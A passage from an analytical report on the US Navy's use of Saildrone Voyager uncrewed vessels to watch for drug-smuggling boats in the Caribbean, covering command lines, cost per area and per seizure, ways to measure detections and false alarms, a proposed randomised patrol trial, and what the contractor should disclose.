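| Buying uncrewed systems for the Navy | Miller's office | Toti |
| Testing them and developing tactics | The Navy's new centre near Norfolk | Fleet Forces Command |
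| Overseeing uncrewed systems in all services | The Pentagon's portfolio manager | Deputy Secretary Steven Feinberg |
| Preparing AUTOWARCOM | Project Agincourt | Hegseth |

The operational lines in the table meet at General Donovan, SOUTHCOM's commander, so he can settle a dispute over where a Voyager should go. It is less clear how the 4th Fleet divides the work with SOUTHCOM's Autonomous Warfare Command. SOUTHCOM wants that command to employ uncrewed systems in every domain, which seems to include the fleet's patrols. The command's equipment at Guantánamo Bay already supports Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere, the successor to the task force that commanded the boat strikes, according to RTVI's Russian-language report *США разместили беспилотные системы на базе в Гуантанамо*. No public order specifies who would have to approve moving a vessel from a JIATF South search to a task for the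 headquarters that runs the strikes.

Miller's office has authority over acquisition, budgets, technical standards and fielding, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Launches Robotic, Autonomous Systems Warfighting Center*. That should make him answerable for the Voyager contract, but public accounts of the contract do not name the office that manages it. The new centre near Norfolk is not taking over uncrewed units already in the fleets, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*.

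Accounts of the Pentagon's own reporting lines conflict. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) says the portfolio manager reports to Feinberg, while Vincent reports that Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, answer directly to Hegseth. But according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the portfolio manager's office leads the project and West leads that office. If all three accounts are right, West answers to both Feinberg and Hegseth for closely related work.

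### What $4.25 a square mile buys

Saildrone puts the cost of its Caribbean surveillance at $4.25 per square nautical mile per day. The company says ten Voyagers covered 12,500 square nautical miles, which puts the total at about $53,000 a day, or $5,300 per vessel. At that price, the 2,700 mission days of 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $14.3 million, or $124 for each of the 116,000 contacts.

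The $16.3 million task order of August 2026 provides a partial check on the company's figure. If it covers the 17 months to the end of 2027, the Navy is spending about $32,000 a day, enough for six Voyagers at $5,300 each. If 20 are still operating, the price has fallen to about $1,600 per vessel per day. Public accounts don't state how many vessels are operating or whether there are other payments for the service, so the task order cannot confirm the company's figure.

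If a cutter detects small boats within 6 nautical miles on either side and a Voyager within 3, five cutters would match ten Voyagers. At $53,000 a day for all ten, the Voyagers are the cheaper way to watch if a cutter costs more than $10,600 a day. A large cutter almost certainly does, since a crew of 120, at an assumed $90,000 a year each, costs nearly $30,000 a day before fuel. If a Voyager's detection range is only 1 nautical mile, the break-even price rises to about $32,000 a day per cutter, and the comparison is much closer. It also leaves out the cutter's ability to board the boats it finds.

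A patrol aircraft compares more favourably with the Voyagers. At 250 knots, with an assumed sweep width of 20 nautical miles, it covers the whole 12,500 square nautical miles in two and a half hours. If a flying hour costs $10,000, a round figure for illustration, two sweeps a day cost $50,000. A go-fast takes about four and a half hours to cross the area at 25 knots, so sweeps 12 hours apart would find roughly 37 per cent of them. At $20,000 an hour, $50,000 would pay for one sweep a day, which would find about 19 per cent. Ten Voyagers would detect about 42 per cent with a range of 3 nautical miles, or 16 per cent with a range of 1. The comparison leaves out the aircraft's transit time, which would favour the Voyagers, and its ability to follow what it finds, which would favour the aircraft.

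Price per area is a poor measure of a programme's worth, because a company can lower it by spreading its vessels more thinly. If the same ten Voyagers patrolled 25,000 square nautical miles, the price would halve to about $2.13, but their chance of detecting a go-fast boat crossing the area would fall from 42 to 32 per cent.

A commander would do better to ask what each seizure costs. In the earlier example of the whole sequence from contact to boarding, about 13 per cent of the boats that sensors detected ended in a successful case. A year of the service at $53,000 a day costs $19.4 million. Combining these figures gives:

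| Smuggling boats crossing the area in a year | Detection range (nautical miles) | Seizures in a year | Cost per seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 6.7 | $2.9 million |
| 120 | 1 | 2.6 | $7.4 million |
| 12 | 3 | 0.7 | $29 million |
| 12 | 1 | 0.3 | $74 million |

The price per square nautical mile is $4.25 in every row. The figures exclude the cost of the cutter that makes the seizure, and are based on the assumption that nobody would have found the boats without the Voyagers.

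### Measuring what the vessels add

A second sensor can show how many boats a Voyager misses. Suppose an aircraft's crew list 40 small boats within 3 nautical miles of several Voyagers, and the Voyagers detected 26 of them, a detection rate of 65 per cent, give or take 15 percentage points. If the Voyagers logged 50 boats in all, the overlap also gives an estimate of the total, 40 × 50/26 = 77, so both missed about 13. The true total is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the aircraft and the Voyagers miss boats independently, and low-profile vessels are hard for both to detect.

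An audit needs a false-alarm rate as well as a detection rate. A practical unit is false alarms per vessel-day, which shows how much work false alarms create for the watch floor. The Navy would have to report unchecked flags separately, because omitting them or counting them as correct would make the software look better than it is.

Interdictions that would not have happened without a USV are harder to count. In the October 2025 seizure, JIATF South had already designated the target, so an aircraft or ship might have found the boat without the Voyager. Before acting on a USV's contact, staff could record whether any other sensor is already tracking the boat and which aircraft or ships are assigned to look for it. An outside reviewer could then sort the cases by whether the USV was necessary, saved time or made no difference.

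Displacement of smuggling to other routes can cancel out a local reduction. If ten fewer smuggling boats a month cross the patrolled area and eight more cross the one next to it, the patrols have prevented at most two crossings a month. Analysts can look for this shift in neighbouring waters, but boat counts will miss cocaine that moves into shipping containers or onto a land route.

| Measure | What is public for the Caribbean and Eastern Pacific |
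|---|---|
| Distance sailed, mission days and contacts | Saildrone's totals for 2023 and 2024 |
| Area covered and price per area | Saildrone's figures |
| Detections confirmed by a second sensor | No rate |
| False alarms per vessel-day | No figure |
| Interdictions with a Voyager's help | One described case, in October 2025 |
| Interdictions that would not otherwise have happened | No estimate |
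| Displacement of routes | No estimate |

The Navy may have some of the missing figures in classified form. The public figures mostly measure activity, and they come from the company that sells the service.

### A comparison of patrol areas

JIATF South could learn much about the vessels' worth by deliberately withholding them from some areas. It might divide the smuggling routes into eight areas and pair those with similar traffic. A coin toss would decide which area in each pair gets Voyagers for the first two months, and then the two would swap. Aircraft would fly the same hours over both, so that analysts count boats in the same way everywhere. The analysts would ignore the first week or so after each swap, because a Voyager at 5 knots takes days to change areas.

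The number of interdictions determines how long this has to run. The 212 boats in the Coast Guard's letter work out at roughly two a month for each of eight areas. If the monthly rate is λ₀ without Voyagers and λ₁ with them, the number of area-months needed under each condition is about

*n* = 7.85(λ₀ + λ₁)/(λ₁ − λ₀)²

for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A rise from 2 to 3 takes 39 area-months, which four areas at a time would supply in about ten months. A rise from 2 to 2.5, still a worthwhile gain, takes 141, or almost three years.

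Smugglers who learn where the Voyagers are may move to areas without them. Interdictions would then fall where the vessels work and rise elsewhere, making a useful deterrent look like a failure. Adding up interdictions across all eight areas, and including some months with no Voyagers anywhere, would help to reveal this displacement but would also lengthen the trial. Commanders might also bias the comparison by sending more cutters wherever the Voyagers report boats. To prevent this, they would have to fix the cutters' positions in advance, and they could reasonably refuse to ignore a good tip to protect an experiment. Airstrikes also complicate the comparison because they remove boats from the count and may frighten others off a route for weeks.

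Even so, a flawed comparison of this kind would be better evidence than anything now public, including the results from the Mona Passage.

Project Agincourt's leaders wrote in a letter of 19 October that "evidence will decide outcomes," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They named competitions, exercises and combat performance as the evidence, but gave no date for the start of operational testing. A long-dwell vessel could do badly by those standards and still be good at watching for smugglers, because its value lies in months of routine patrol. But the letter leaves regional commanders free to choose their own mix of systems, so Donovan could set a test that suits his area.

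### What the contractor has to disclose

The company that runs the vessels also holds most of the evidence needed to judge them. If the contract requires only processed contacts, the Navy cannot check what the software discarded. The Navy needs the radar tracks, a sample of the raw images and a fixed definition of a contact. Under US procurement rules, the government's rights in technical data depend largely on who paid to develop the technology. Because Saildrone developed the Voyager as a commercial product, the Navy should not assume that it can inspect the detection software unless the contract allows it.

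Coast Guard rules require operators of commercial vessels to report accidents that cause death, injury needing professional treatment, or more than $75,000 in property damage. Even where these rules apply to a Voyager, it could wreck a fishing crew's open boat without meeting any of the thresholds. The rules also don't cover near misses, which are far more common and would reveal a fault earlier. The contract could require a report of every collision and every pass within a set distance, with a copy to someone outside the office that buys the service. Without such a requirement, the public may have to rely on anonymous sources, as it did after the 2025 California accidents.

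Saildrone has good reason to protect its reputation with the Navy. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again* reports that Saildrone and another firm, Blue Water Autonomy, have sued over their exclusion from a competition to build medium-sized uncrewed vessels. Publishing a failure rate could hurt Saildrone's chances of winning larger contracts. Its figures may still be accurate, but this is a reason for someone else to check them.

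The Navy's new centre near Norfolk could do the checking. It will test uncrewed systems in realistic conditions and pass performance data to programme managers, according to ExecutiveGov. It belongs to the Navy, so it isn't fully independent, but it reports through a different chain from the officials who buy the systems. Its public description does not make clear whether it will test vessels that the Navy hires rather than owns.

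Congress requested both GAO audits through House committee reports, and has since focused on how the programmes are organised. National Law Review describes section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which would authorise a robotics command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing. The same organisation would then both promote autonomous systems and judge them. The provision was only in the Senate version and might not survive into the final act. The November memo also sets a 31 December deadline for consulting Congress on the powers AUTOWARCOM would need. West and Strasiser wrote that if legislation does not follow, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

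None of these measures would require the Navy to report how many smuggling boats the Voyagers find or miss. The armed services committees could ask for those figures in the next defence bill, along with false alarms and accidents. The sensors' exact ranges could go in a classified annex.
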